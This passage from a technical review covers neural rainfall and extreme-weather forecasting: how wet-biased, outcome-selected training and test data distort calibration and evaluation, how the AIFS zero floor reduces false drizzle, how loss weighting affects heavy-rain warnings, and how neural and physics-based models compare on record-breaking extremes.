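a(y) = min{1, q_min + (m/D) Σ_j [1 − exp(−y_j/s)]}

Here y_j is the rain rate at one pixel and one time, and D is the number of such values. Each sequence has three maps of 128 by 128 pixels, so D is 49,152. The term in square brackets is 0 for a dry pixel and approaches 1 in heavy rain. Metzl and colleagues set s to 1 mm/h, m to 2 and q_min to 0.004.

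An entirely dry sequence has a 0.4% chance of acceptance. Uniform rain of only 0.02 mm/h raises that to about 4%, and uniform rain of 0.7 mm/h makes acceptance certain. DGMR's training data was sampled with smaller values, 0.1 for m and 0.0002 for q_min, which gave the wettest sequences a 10% chance of acceptance, about 500 times that of a dry sequence.

Because the bracketed term levels off, the formula favors widespread rain over intense rain. A thunderstorm that drops 10 mm/h on 5% of the area has a 10% chance of being accepted, while drizzle of 0.2 mm/h over the whole area has a 37% chance.

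A type of sequence becomes more common after sampling if its chance of acceptance exceeds the average, which was 6.84% in the German training data. According to the formula, rain of 0.1 mm/h exceeds that average once it covers slightly more than a third of the area. The wet-biased German dataset therefore over-represents widespread drizzle and under-represents small patches of drizzle in otherwise dry maps.

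### How selection changes the learned probabilities

A generative nowcasting model learns the distribution of outcomes y that follow an input x, such as recent satellite images. If the developers accept each case with a probability that depends on its outcome, Bayes' theorem gives the distribution in the selected data:

p_selected(y | x) = a(y) p(y | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average acceptance probability over all the outcomes that could follow x, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

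Suppose 1,000 situations look the same when the forecast starts, and rain follows in 100 of them. If each rainy case has a 0.4 chance of being accepted into the dataset and each dry case has a 0.004 chance, the dataset will contain about 40 of the rainy cases and 3.6 of the 900 dry ones. A model that learns the selected data perfectly will then forecast a 92% chance of rain (40/43.6), when the true chance is 10%.

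Selection multiplies the true odds of rain by the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities, which is 100 in this example. A true chance of 1% becomes 50%, and a true chance of 50% becomes 99%. The chance doesn't change if the input determines whether it will rain, so the distortion is largest where forecasts are most uncertain.

Selecting cases by their input would not have this effect. If the chance of acceptance depends only on x, it cancels between the numerator and Z(x). The dataset then contains more situations that look rainy, but rain follows them as often as it does in reality. This is called covariate shift, and machine learning has standard methods for handling it. Metzl and colleagues stress that those methods do not help when the outcome determines the selection.

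p_selected has the same form as the forecast that scores best on a test set selected by outcome. A perfect model trained on wet-biased data would therefore look perfectly calibrated on a test set selected in the same way, but it would forecast far too much rain in continuous use.

This reasoning assumes unlimited data and a network that learns the distribution exactly. Real networks have limited capacity and few examples of the heaviest rain, so Metzl and colleagues tested how much of the predicted shift occurs in practice.

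### Two training sets and two test sets

Metzl and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a rain map over many small steps. The network has 82 million parameters. It takes satellite images from the current time and the previous 30 minutes, with no radar data, and predicts radar reflectivity over a 128 km square in Germany at the current time and 15 and 30 minutes later. The team chose satellite input because satellites cover nearly the whole globe, while good radar coverage is mostly limited to land in industrialized countries.

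All the data came from May to October, with 2015 to 2018 used for training, 2019 for validation and 2020 for testing. The wet-biased training set contained 425,713 sequences. As a control, Metzl and colleagues drew a random sample of the same size from the same 6.2 million candidates. The two models had the same design, random seed and training settings.

The experiment used two test sets of 122,644 sequences each, one selected with the acceptance formula and one drawn at random. Testing both models on both sets separates the effect of the training data from that of the test data. Each model produced an ensemble of 20 forecasts for every test case.

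In the table, reflectivities of 10, 30 and 38 dBZ correspond to roughly 0.1, 2.6 and 10 mm/h. The mean-rank bias measures where the observation falls among the 20 ensemble members. It runs from −1, where every observation lies below all the members, to +1, where every observation lies above them. A negative value means the model forecasts too much rain. The calculation excludes pixels where the observation and all the members are below 10 dBZ.

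| Score | Wet-biased training, representative test | Representative training, representative test | Wet-biased training, wet-biased test | Representative training, wet-biased test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, 10 dBZ | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Frequency bias, 30 dBZ | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Frequency bias, 38 dBZ | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| CSI, 10 dBZ | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.363 | 0.299 |
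| CSI, 30 dBZ | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| CSI, 38 dBZ | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS (lower is better) | 0.627 | 0.661 | 3.911 | 4.318 |
| Mean-rank bias | −0.065 | −0.045 | +0.260 | +0.295 |

### One model, opposite verdicts

The model trained on wet-biased data forecast rain of at least 10 dBZ 1.54 times as often as it occurred in the representative test set (95% interval 1.41 to 1.71), but only 0.69 times as often as it occurred in the wet-biased test set (0.67 to 0.72). A developer who saw only the second result would try to make the model forecast more light rain, when it already forecast too much on representative data.

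The wet-biased test set also made the model look too dry at the higher thresholds. The model did forecast too little moderate and heavy rain, but the wet-biased set greatly exaggerated the shortfall. At 38 dBZ, the frequency bias was 0.23 on that set and 0.69 on the representative one.

The forecaster's dilemma causes the reversal, because the acceptance formula selects test cases by the rain that later fell. Between the two test sets, the mean-rank bias rose by 0.325 for the model trained on wet-biased data and by 0.340 for the other, so the reversal does not depend on the training data. Metzl and colleagues also tested the first model on Italian data from outside its training region and seven years after its training period. Its mean-rank bias was −0.038 on a representative sample and +0.259 on a wet-biased one.

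The reversal in the mean-rank bias comes from light rain. When Metzl and colleagues left out pixels in which nothing exceeded 20 dBZ, the model no longer appeared to forecast too much rain on the representative set, but the gap between the two test sets remained.

The same pattern may explain an inconsistency in the DGMR results. Ravuri and colleagues corrected most of their test scores for the selection of cases, including a diagram that compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. Metzl and colleagues point out that, in this diagram, DGMR forecasts too much rain. In the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation takes each position among the ensemble members, it forecasts too little. Ravuri and colleagues could not correct the histogram because their software did not accept weights.

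They argued that a perfect forecast should still produce a flat histogram without the correction. That would hold if the selection depended only on the input, but DGMR's rule also counts the rain that falls during the forecast period. In the example above, a perfect ensemble has rain in 10% of its members, while rain falls in 92% of the selected cases. Most observations would then lie above most of the members, so the histogram would be skewed toward the high ranks.

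### What wet-biased training changed

As predicted, the model with wet-biased training forecast more rain at every threshold on both test sets, but the effect was small. On the representative test set, it forecast light rain 54% more often than it occurred, compared with 38% for the model with representative training. Representative training therefore removed only about 30% of the excess. Metzl and colleagues attribute the rest to the model itself but do not identify the mechanism. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecasts drizzle too often.

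A model that had fully learned the wet-biased distribution would have a mean-rank bias near zero on the wet-biased test set. The bias there was +0.295 after representative training and +0.260 after wet-biased training, so wet-biased training removed only about an eighth of it. One possible reason is that rainy maps also contain large dry areas, so the network saw many dry pixels even though it saw few entirely dry sequences.

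Wet-biased training also gave a higher CSI at every threshold and a better threshold-weighted CRPS on both test sets. A model can raise its CSI by forecasting an event more often, but that does not seem to be the whole explanation here. At 10 dBZ on the representative test set, the published scores imply that the model with wet-biased training forecast more rain and was also right slightly more often when it did. It caught about 42% of the rain, and about 27% of its rain forecasts were correct, compared with about 35% and 25% for the model with representative training.

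The likely reason is the number of rainy examples. The wet-biased set contains every candidate sequence whose acceptance probability reached 1, while the random sample contains only about 7% of them, so the network with wet-biased training was trained on about 15 times as many of the wettest sequences. The experiment compares two ways of using a fixed amount of computation, about five days on one GPU for each model. It does not test a model trained on all 6.2 million candidates, which would include every wet sequence without distorting the probabilities but would require far more computation.

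Metzl and colleagues conclude that wet-biased training is a reasonable trade-off because it improves skill for rain and worsens calibration only modestly. Their results support this for the model they tested, but they trained each version only once, and their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test weeks, not the variation between training runs. Wet-biased training changed the mean-rank bias by only 0.020 on the representative test set, and different random seeds might produce differences of a similar size. Sun and colleagues trained each version of FourCastNet five times to account for this variation. Random seeds are less likely to explain the effect of the test set, because it appears within each trained model.

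The forecasts also reached only 30 minutes ahead, and their scores barely changed over that time, so the task was close to estimating current rain from satellite images. Selection distorts probabilities most when the outcome is uncertain, so the training effect should be larger at longer lead times. A model with radar input would have less uncertainty in the first few minutes, so its effect should be smaller at first. No experiment has tested either prediction yet, and the size of the effect could also differ for other kinds of generative model.

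### Choosing the guidance strength

Developers use test or validation scores to choose settings, so a misleading test set can make a model worse. Metzl and colleagues showed this with classifier-free guidance, a common way of making a diffusion model follow its input more closely. During training, they withheld the satellite images 10% of the time, so the network also learned to produce rain maps without them. When it makes a forecast, the software combines the two estimates at every step:

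D = D_without + γ (D_with − D_without)

With γ = 1 the result is the ordinary forecast. With γ = 2 the satellite images have twice as much influence, so signs of rain in the images lead to heavier rain in the forecast.

Metzl and colleagues tried guidance strengths of 1, 2 and 4 on the model with wet-biased training.

| Test set | γ | Frequency bias, 10 dBZ | Frequency bias, 38 dBZ | CSI, 10 dBZ | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Mean-rank bias |
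|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 1 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.198 | 0.627 | −0.065 |
| Representative | 2 | 1.69 | 2.14 | 0.241 | 0.674 | −0.122 |
| Representative | 4 | 2.06 | 6.47 | 0.249 | 0.916 | −0.219 |
| Wet-biased | 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.363 | 3.911 | +0.260 |
| Wet-biased | 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.439 | 3.520 | +0.197 |
| Wet-biased | 4 | 0.94 | 2.25 | 0.495 | 3.453 | +0.056 |

On the wet-biased test set, a developer would probably choose a strength of 4, because it gives the mean-rank bias closest to zero, a frequency bias for light rain of almost 1, and the highest CSI. Only the frequency bias at 38 dBZ and the reliability of the probabilities for heavier rain indicate a problem. On the representative set, the model at that strength forecasts heavy rain more than six times as often as it occurs, and the threshold-weighted CRPS and mean-rank bias are both best at a strength of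 1.

The CSI would have misled the developer on the representative set too, since it was higher at strengths of 2 and 4 than at 1. Evaluating a model on a representative set therefore also requires a proper score or a check of the frequency bias. The experiment tested only three strengths. The model forecast too little heavy rain at a strength of 1 and too much at 2, so a strength in between might do better for heavy rain, though it would probably worsen the excess of light rain.

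The same problem can affect any setting that developers choose by its score. Pablos Sarabia and colleagues turn their model's probabilities into rain amounts using thresholds that they tune on a validation set for each rain class and lead time. Tuning them on a wet-biased validation set would favor lower thresholds and therefore more forecast rain. Zhang, Long and colleagues tuned NowcastNet mainly on the CSI for rain of 16, 32 and 64 mm/h, a score that does not reliably show when a model forecasts too much rain.

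### Weighting the selected cases back

Inverse probability weighting can recover representative scores from a wet-biased test set. Each case counts in proportion to how unlikely its selection was:

score = Σ_i w_i S_i / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = 1/a(y_i)

where S_i is the score of case i. In the earlier example, each of the 40 selected rainy cases gets a weight of 2.5 and stands for 100 real ones. The 3.6 dry cases each get a weight of 250 and stand for 900. The weighted frequency of rain is again 10%. For a ratio such as the frequency bias, one weights the counts in the numerator and the denominator before dividing.

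The method worked well in the German experiment. For the model with wet-biased training, the weighted estimate of the frequency bias was 1.540 at 10 dBZ and 0.667 at 38 dBZ, compared with 1.541 and 0.687 on the representative test set. The estimated CSI was within 0.001 of the test-set value at every threshold for both models, and the estimates also ranked the guidance strengths correctly. Ravuri and colleagues had earlier compared DGMR's weighted CSI on selected cases with its CSI on complete radar maps and found no difference.

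Large weights can make the estimate unreliable. If the small example happened to include two dry cases instead of 3.6, the estimated frequency of rain would be 17%; with six, it would be 6%. A large test set reduces this problem. Dry cases also tend to have similar scores, so it matters less which ones the sample includes. In the German experiment, the weighted estimates had about the same uncertainty as the direct ones.

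The method requires that every candidate had some chance of selection and that researchers know that chance. A fixed rain threshold, like the one in *A curated UK rain radar data set*, fails the first requirement because weighting cannot recover a kind of weather that is entirely absent. SEVIR fails the second because its developers chose many events from damage reports, which left ordinary weather without a known chance of inclusion. A study that uses only SEVIR therefore cannot estimate how often its model would falsely forecast rain in continuous use.

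Metzl and colleagues recommend that developers record the acceptance probability of every case and never set it to zero. They consider wet-biased training acceptable, but say developers should test and tune on representative data or use weighted scores.

### Other evidence

The practice continues in recent work. Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026) presented *IRENE*, a nowcasting model for Italy, a month before the German experiment appeared. They selected 359,000 radar sequences with a version of DGMR's formula and used the last 5% as the test set, so the test set is biased toward wet weather in the same way as the training data. They report that IRENE's rank histograms are flatter than those of DGMR and a conventional extrapolation method, and interpret this as better calibration.

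That conclusion does not follow for continuous use, because a model that forecasts too much rain could also produce a flat histogram on such a test set. Camilletti and colleagues could recompute IRENE's scores by weighting each sequence by the inverse of its chance of selection, which their formula makes known and nonzero. Those chances range from 0.01% to about 10%, so one dry sequence would count as much as 1,000 of the wettest, and the 17,950 test cases might include very few dry ones. The comparison with DGMR is also complicated because they used a version trained on British data without adapting it to Italy.

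Zhang, Long and colleagues tested NowcastNet on both selected and uniformly sampled cases. Because rain is scarce in uniform samples, they made those test sets three times as large as the selected ones, with 288,000 American and 120,000 Chinese sequences. But they trained all their neural models on data selected in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show how the training data affected performance.

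There is very little other evidence on the training side, and Metzl and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how this kind of selection affects generative nowcasting models. Ravuri and colleagues came closest. They tried weighting DGMR's training examples to undo the selection, found no significant advantage and left the weights out, but did not report the test in detail. Metzl and colleagues trained a third model with such weights, and its calibration shifted nearly as much as with representative training, which supports their explanation that the selection itself caused the shift. Pablos Sarabia and colleagues say that a dataset restricted to rainy days limited an earlier forecasting model, Nowcast-to-Forecast, but they did not test this.

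None of these studies varied the share of light rain on its own. Metzl and colleagues' selection made dry sequences and small patches of drizzle rarer, but widespread drizzle and heavy rain more common, so their results do not show what happens when light rain is scarce. A direct test would be to train several models on different numbers of sequences with only light rain, keeping the numbers of dry and heavy-rain sequences fixed.

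## Experiments that change the loss or the output layer

Poor forecasts can result from the training objective as well as from scarce data. Researchers can test whether the objective is responsible by keeping the data fixed and changing the loss function or the network's last layer. Drizzle is a useful test case for global models. Their archives contain an enormous number of dry and slightly wet cases, so scarce data is unlikely to explain errors in drizzle forecasts.

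### Too much drizzle

ECMWF runs a neural forecaster, AIFS Single, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. AIFS Single works in six-hour steps on a grid of about 28 km, and ECMWF trains it on squared error. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) compares the version released in 2025 with its experimental predecessor. ECMWF has since moved to version 2 (ECMWF, *Blog from May, 2026*, 2026), but the comparison is still a rare controlled test of an output layer.

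At European weather stations in 2023, the predecessor forecast daily rain of less than 1 mm far too often and rain above 10 mm too rarely. The IFS also forecast light rain too often, but less so. The predecessor and GraphCast both sometimes forecast negative rainfall. FuXi, another global neural forecaster, had the same excess of light rain, and its forecasts had no negative values only because a later step replaced them with zero.

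### Why squared error struggles at zero

During training, software calculates how the loss would change if an output changed slightly. This slope is called the gradient. For a forecast p and an observed amount o, the squared error (p − o)² has the gradient

2(p − o).

Training moves the forecast up if the gradient is negative and down if it is positive. Moldovan and colleagues use three cases to show what happens near zero:

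| Forecast (mm) | Observed (mm) | Gradient | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | raises the forecast |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.4 | raises the forecast |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.4 | lowers the forecast |

A forecast of −0.2 mm for a dry place is effectively right, but training corrects it just as it would a forecast that underestimates real drizzle. In principle, a network could group its dry cases slightly below zero, but training would keep pushing them up.

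The push continues past zero until the forecast p reaches μ, the average observed rain over a group of nearly dry cases that the network cannot tell apart. It ends there because the average gradient over those cases is 2(p − μ). Rain is never negative, so μ is above zero if even a few of these cases had drizzle. With a 5% chance of 1 mm, for example, the forecast settles at 0.05 mm. This is the conditional mean again, so the network forecasts a little rain everywhere that rain is possible.

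Moldovan and colleagues conclude that dry cases end up scattered around zero, where they mix with real drizzle. That is plausible, but the conditional mean cannot explain why a different output layer would help. The conditional mean of rain is never negative, so a network that cannot output negative values has the same ideal forecast as one that can, 0.05 mm in the example.

The difference probably lies in how easily a network can produce the ideal forecast. Over the Sahara on a cloudless day, the ideal rainfall forecast is exactly zero. If a network's output has no lower limit and its errors are typically 0.05 mm in either direction, it will forecast a trace of rain at about half of the grid points.

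### A floor at zero

The revised AIFS passes its rain output η through the ReLU function:

rain = max(0, η).

The function is part of the network during training, so the loss depends only on the final value. If a place stays dry and η is −0.2 or −5, the error is zero and training does not adjust the rain output. The network no longer has to produce exactly zero, because any negative number gives the same result. ECMWF also had to change how it scales rain. The usual step of subtracting the mean would have moved zero rain away from zero, so Moldovan and colleagues only divided by the standard deviation.

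Replacing negative values with zero after training is simpler but does not have this effect. The false drizzle remains, and removing only the negative errors raises the average rainfall.

A drawback of the floor is that some errors no longer correct the rain output. If η is −0.2 and 3 mm of rain falls, the squared error is 9, but the gradient through the ReLU is zero. Moldovan and colleagues discuss a "leaky" version that lets a small part of the correction through, but they did not test it. They did add limits for other variables. For instance, the network now forecasts convective rain, which comes from rising warm air, as a fraction of total rain, so convective rain can no longer exceed the total.

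Although the loss does not depend on how far η falls below zero, the model in effect learned a scale of dryness in the negative values. Moldovan and colleagues removed the ReLU from the trained model and mapped η, which was strongly negative over deserts such as the Sahara and rose smoothly toward zero near areas of rain.

Their explanation is that the network calculates all its forecasts from one shared internal description of the atmosphere, and training on humidity keeps improving this description even where the rain output gets no correction. Because the rain output is a smooth function of the description, it keeps falling as the air gets drier. The correlations they report fit this account but are weak. Where η was negative, its correlation with measures of moisture was about 0.3, so moisture accounts for only about 9% of the variation. In moderate rain, the strongest correlation was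 with rising air, at about 0.5. These figures come from a single five-day forecast.

In the same forecast, a version of the model without the floor predicted zero or negative rainfall at about 10% of grid points, compared with 30% for the model with the floor. The version without the floor instead predicted more light rain of up to 0.5 mm in six hours, which covered about 60% of points, compared with 40% with the floor.

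### Retraining without the floor

The revised model also had more years of data and new variables, among other changes from its predecessor. To isolate the effect of the floor, Moldovan and colleagues retrained it with the same data and settings, leaving out only the floor for total rain. They scored both versions for June to August 2023 with SEEPS, which sorts each day's rain at a station into dry, light or heavy according to the local climate.

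The version without the floor did about as well as the predecessor. The complete model improved rain forecasts by up to 12% at short lead times, and its four-day rain forecasts were about as good as the predecessor's three-day ones. In this experiment, most of the improvement in rain therefore came from the floor, a change to the output layer that required no additional rain data.

SEEPS suits this change particularly well because much of the score depends on separating dry days from light rain. Its "heavy" class covers roughly the wettest third of rainy days, so the score provides little information about performance on extremes.

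In the reports that the journal published with the preprint, *AIFS 1.1.0* (2025), one referee asked whether setting every forecast below 0.1 mm per day to zero in the old model would have achieved the same result. This is a good question because the comparison of 10% and 30% dry points counts even a thousandth of a millimeter as rain. The published paper does not include that test. The model does not use its rain forecast as input to the next step, so the floor cannot directly improve the rest of the forecast, and a correction applied afterwards might capture part of the gain.

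The referee also suspected that blurrier forecasts might explain the better scores. Moldovan and colleagues responded by showing that the revised model kept about as much fine detail as its predecessor. They showed this only for the height of a pressure surface, not for rain.

The fix substantially reduced the drizzle, but the revised model still forecast slightly too much light rain compared with the IFS. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, which covers more than one version, also describes recurring six-hour totals below about 0.1 mm over the Sahara, where they look impossible.

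Forecasts of heavy rain did not improve in the same way. In tests covering every day of the year and a range of rain amounts, the revised model still forecast more than 10 mm per day too rarely. For such rain, both AIFS versions did worse than the IFS on the Peirce score, which is the share of events that a model forecasts minus the share of non-events for which it gives a false alarm. This was expected, because the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and squared error still rewards the conditional mean. Moldovan and colleagues also point to the model's grid, which is coarser than the IFS grid.

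Loss weights caused a separate rain problem. Soon after the first operational release, ECMWF found that the model sometimes forecast rain day after day at particular grid points, including one in the Fens in England, even under clear skies. The false rain was often 1 or 2 mm per day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF traced it to too much emphasis on soil moisture in training. Reducing soil moisture's contribution to the loss by a factor of 100 removed the false rain and left overall skill about the same.

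### Giving heavy rain more weight

When training data contain little heavy rain, the most direct remedy is to make errors on it count for more. Pujol, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks*, tested this at weather stations in France. Their network combines station observations with forecasts from two physics-based models to estimate the probability that rain over the next 1 to 24 hours will exceed a threshold. They set the thresholds so that between 5% and 0.1% of cases exceeded them, which for 24-hour rain in the Mediterranean region meant 14 to 90 mm.

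The experiment compared three losses. The first is cross-entropy, the standard loss for probabilities, which penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The second is a weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies that penalty by 1/s when the event occurs and by 1/(1 − s) when it does not, where s is the event's overall frequency. The third is a smooth version of the Peirce score.

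Weighting changes what the best forecast is. If the true probability is q, the weighted loss is smallest at

p = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + s(1 − q)].

This multiplies the odds of the event by (1 − s)/s, where s is the event's frequency. For an event that occurs 5% of the time, the factor is 19, so a true probability of 5% becomes 50%, and 20% becomes 83%. Choosing training cases by their outcome distorts probabilities in the same way. The Peirce loss distorts them more, because its best output is 1 when the true probability is at least s and 0 otherwise. For the same event, the forecast then cannot distinguish a 10% chance from a 90% chance.

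With a warning threshold of 50%, the network trained on plain cross-entropy missed most events, while the other two caught many more but also raised many more false alarms. When Pujol and colleagues lowered the plain network's threshold to s, its Peirce score was close to 0.8, similar to the scores of the other two. Weighting therefore gave no clear gain in skill. It mainly changed how readily the network issues a warning, which a user can also do by changing the threshold, without retraining the network or losing the probabilities.

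The Peirce score can also be high when most warnings are false alarms. Suppose an event occurs in 100 of 100,000 cases, and a model predicts 85 of these events but warns in 5% of the other cases. Its Peirce score is 0.80, although it raises 4,995 false alarms and fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. Pujol and colleagues accept more false alarms because they consider a missed flood much worse.

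The test set included ordinary days as well as wet ones, so the result covers the whole range of weather in the data. But the test set was only 5% of three years, or about 55 days. That leaves roughly eight of the rarest 24-hour events in the Mediterranean region, some of which may come from the same storm.

### Long-tailed learning

Long-tailed learning is the study of how to classify images when some classes have few examples. Huang and colleagues applied several of its techniques to rain over southern China. Their networks correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts using satellite rain estimates. The team used data from 2007 to 2011 for training and validation and data from 2012 for testing.

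Besides resampling, the researchers tried three techniques that change the loss. Logit adjustment shifts each class's score according to how common the class is. Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the network already gets right. The third technique adds random noise to the scores during training, with more noise for rarer classes. The table shows the results for rain of at least 50 mm in six hours, averaged over five training runs. The share of correct forecasts is calculated from the published false alarm ratio.

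| Method | Events caught | Forecasts that were correct | Frequency bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based forecast, uncorrected | 1.3% | 11.9% | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Standard network | 12.6% | 8.0% | 1.62 | 0.050 |
| with resampling | 11.1% | 7.0% | 1.68 | 0.044 |
| with logit adjustment | 10.2% | 7.7% | 1.35 | 0.045 |
| with focal loss | 11.3% | 9.0% | 1.31 | 0.051 |
| with noise on the scores | 12.3% | 8.2% | 1.48 | 0.051 |
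| DPSformer | 22.0% | 8.9% | 2.48 | 0.067 |

None of the borrowed techniques improved the CSI by more than 0.001. Huang and colleagues suggest that these methods assume all classes are equally common in the test data, whereas heavy rain is just as rare in testing as in training. They expect the methods to overcompensate for rare classes, but logit adjustment made the network forecast heavy rain less often. A supplementary comparison indicates that the standard network already used class weights. A simpler explanation may be that these weights left less for the other techniques to improve.

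The paper's own model, DPSformer, has a second branch that keeps the full spatial resolution, and its loss rewards overlap between forecast and observed areas of heavy rain. It correctly forecast 75% more heavy-rain events than the standard network and forecast heavy rain 54% more often, so its higher CSI does not come only from more frequent forecasts. It still forecast heavy rain two and a half times as often as heavy rain occurred, and 91% of those forecasts were wrong.

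Huang and colleagues added the components one at a time. Finer features raised the CSI from 0.050 to 0.055, the second branch raised it to 0.060, and the special loss raised it to 0.067. The loss accounted for about 40% of the total gain but increased the frequency bias from 1.99 to 2.48. A rival method built around another loss, OBDice, reached a CSI of 0.056 with a frequency bias of 1.05, so a smaller gain was possible without so much overforecasting.

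DPSformer had the highest CSI at all five thresholds, from 0.1 to 50 mm, on the full test year, so by that score it improved on heavy rain without doing worse on light rain. In the 1% of test maps with the most widespread heavy rain, its CSI was about 0.18, twice that of the next best method. This result is less reliable because the maps were selected by the rain that fell, which favors a model that forecasts too much rain.

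### Forecasting a warning instead of an amount

Nowcasting models usually forecast the rain rate every five minutes, but the German weather service issues its warnings for totals over an hour or longer. In *Training of AI-based nowcasting models for rainfall early warning*, Ayzel and Heistermann (2025) therefore trained separate networks to forecast where the next hour's rain would reach 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 40 mm. They compared these with a network of the same design trained to forecast rain rates with a squared-error loss.

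The specialized networks' CSI was about 0.06 higher than the next best method's at every threshold. They also did better when the scoring allowed for small location errors. At 20 mm or more, the network trained on squared error did worse than assuming that the current rain would continue. At 40 mm, no method had much skill.

The gain has several possible causes, because the specialized networks differed in more than their target. Their loss was a smooth approximation of the CSI, the main score in the comparison. A model that aims for a high CSI should also warn at low probabilities. If its CSI is J, then adding a warning for a case with probability q adds q expected hits and 1 − q expected false alarms. This raises the CSI whenever

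q > J / (1 + J).

For a CSI of 0.1, that means warning whenever the probability exceeds 9%. A network trained on squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, so it warns only when that average reaches the rainfall threshold, which is rare for heavy rain. Some of the gain may therefore come from warning at lower probabilities, as in the French experiment. One way to check would be to lower the rainfall amount at which the squared-error network's forecast counts as a warning.

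The training data differed too. Each specialized network learned only from times when rain somewhere in the area reached that network's threshold, while the squared-error network learned from all times with at least 5 mm of rain.

This experiment tested only heavy-rain events, whereas the French and Chinese experiments tested the whole distribution of weather. Ayzel and Heistermann took all training and test cases from 19,613 events that they selected from a larger catalogue of heavy rain in Germany. The scores therefore count false alarms within these events but not on ordinary days, when a network trained only on heavy-rain events might issue many warnings.

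## Large-sample tests on extremes and broken records

The experiments so far retrained a network to isolate one cause. Large-sample tests instead compare forecasts from models that are already trained, over a year or more and usually over the whole globe. They cover thousands of extremes and can show which system forecasts them better, but they are poor at showing why, because the systems differ in training data, grid, initial conditions and type of forecast all at once.

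### Extremes that the archive contains

Messori and colleagues searched the literature on 30 October 2026 for peer-reviewed studies comparing data-driven and physics-based forecasts of extremes up to a few weeks ahead. Only a handful of the 73 studies they kept deal explicitly with broken records. The rest concern weather that is rare but present in the training data, such as temperatures above the local 95th percentile. The table gives the review's findings on such weather.

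| Type of extreme | Neural forecasters usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | tropics, summer heat, short to medium lead times | high latitudes; many land points at longer lead times |
| Strong wind | point-by-point scores in some regions | peak winds in storms, strength of jets |
| Heavy rain | high-resolution models; location of the heaviest rain | comparisons of single forecasts at extreme thresholds |
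| Atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) | moisture transport and location | detection, strength and size |
| Tropical cyclones | track | intensity |
| Extremes beyond two weeks | longer lead times | shorter lead times, atypical events, cold waves |

Neural forecasters tend to predict the location and timing of extremes well, while physics-based models tend to predict their intensity well. Much of this difference follows from the training target, since most of the studies tested single forecasts from networks trained to minimize squared error or a similar loss. The review found much less evidence on ensembles. GenCast, a neural ensemble from Google DeepMind, forecast extreme heat, extreme cold and high winds better than ECMWF's ensemble, but its own developers ran that test.

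The same pattern appears in forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) compared six neural forecasters with physics-based models at this range in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*. Several matched or beat the physics-based forecasts on average temperature error, but their maps were blurred and most of them understated heat peaks. The physics-based IFS caught a larger share of the extreme heat than any of the six.

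Which system is more useful can also depend on the user. The review describes an analysis by Olivetti and colleagues of how much forecasts are worth to someone deciding whether to pay for protection. The physics-based HRES catches more extremes, so it is worth more when protection is cheap compared with the possible loss. The neural AIFS is worth more when protection is expensive because it raises fewer false alarms.

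Messori and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to how researchers set up the comparison. Early studies started neural forecasters from ERA5 and physics-based models from operational data, so the two did not have the same information. Results also vary by region. Olivetti and Messori found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics but did worse at higher latitudes, possibly because the training loss gives more weight to the larger grid cells near the equator.

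### The record test of 2018 and 2020

The review concludes that physics-based models still outperform neural ones on record-breaking events. It relies mainly on Zhang and colleagues, who ran the first systematic global test. They compared archived forecasts from three neural models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with those from the physics-based HRES. All four models produce single forecasts rather than ensembles.

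The test cases were about 249,000 local heat, cold and wind records set in 2020, relative to ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. Across all 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three neural models beat it on wind. On the records alone, HRES had smaller errors than the neural models for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a day or two ahead and narrowed beyond five days. The ranking was the same in the 2018 data.

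The neural models also forecast too few records. Two days ahead, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, because they forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm. The error of HRES stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the neural models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang calls this "an implicit ceiling" that physics-based models do not have.

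Scoring only observed records favors models that exaggerate, so Zhang and colleagues ran several checks. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down to trade missed records against false alarms, and HRES did better across the range of shifts. They also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again had the smaller error.

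Some details of the design favored GraphCast, which makes its deficit more convincing. The version that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so some values above the 1979–2017 record were already within its training range. The operational version was fine-tuned on data that included the test year.

### A ceiling or an average

The main alternative explanation is that the three neural models forecast something close to the conditional mean. Even a perfect conditional mean usually falls further short when the selected outcomes are more extreme, so a shortfall that grows with the record margin does not prove that the models' forecasts have a ceiling.

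The rate of growth is more informative. In the earlier model, where the outcome Y is a predictable signal S plus unpredictable noise N, the average shortfall on days with outcome y is

E[Y − S | Y = y] = (y − m) × σ_N² / (σ_S² + σ_N²),

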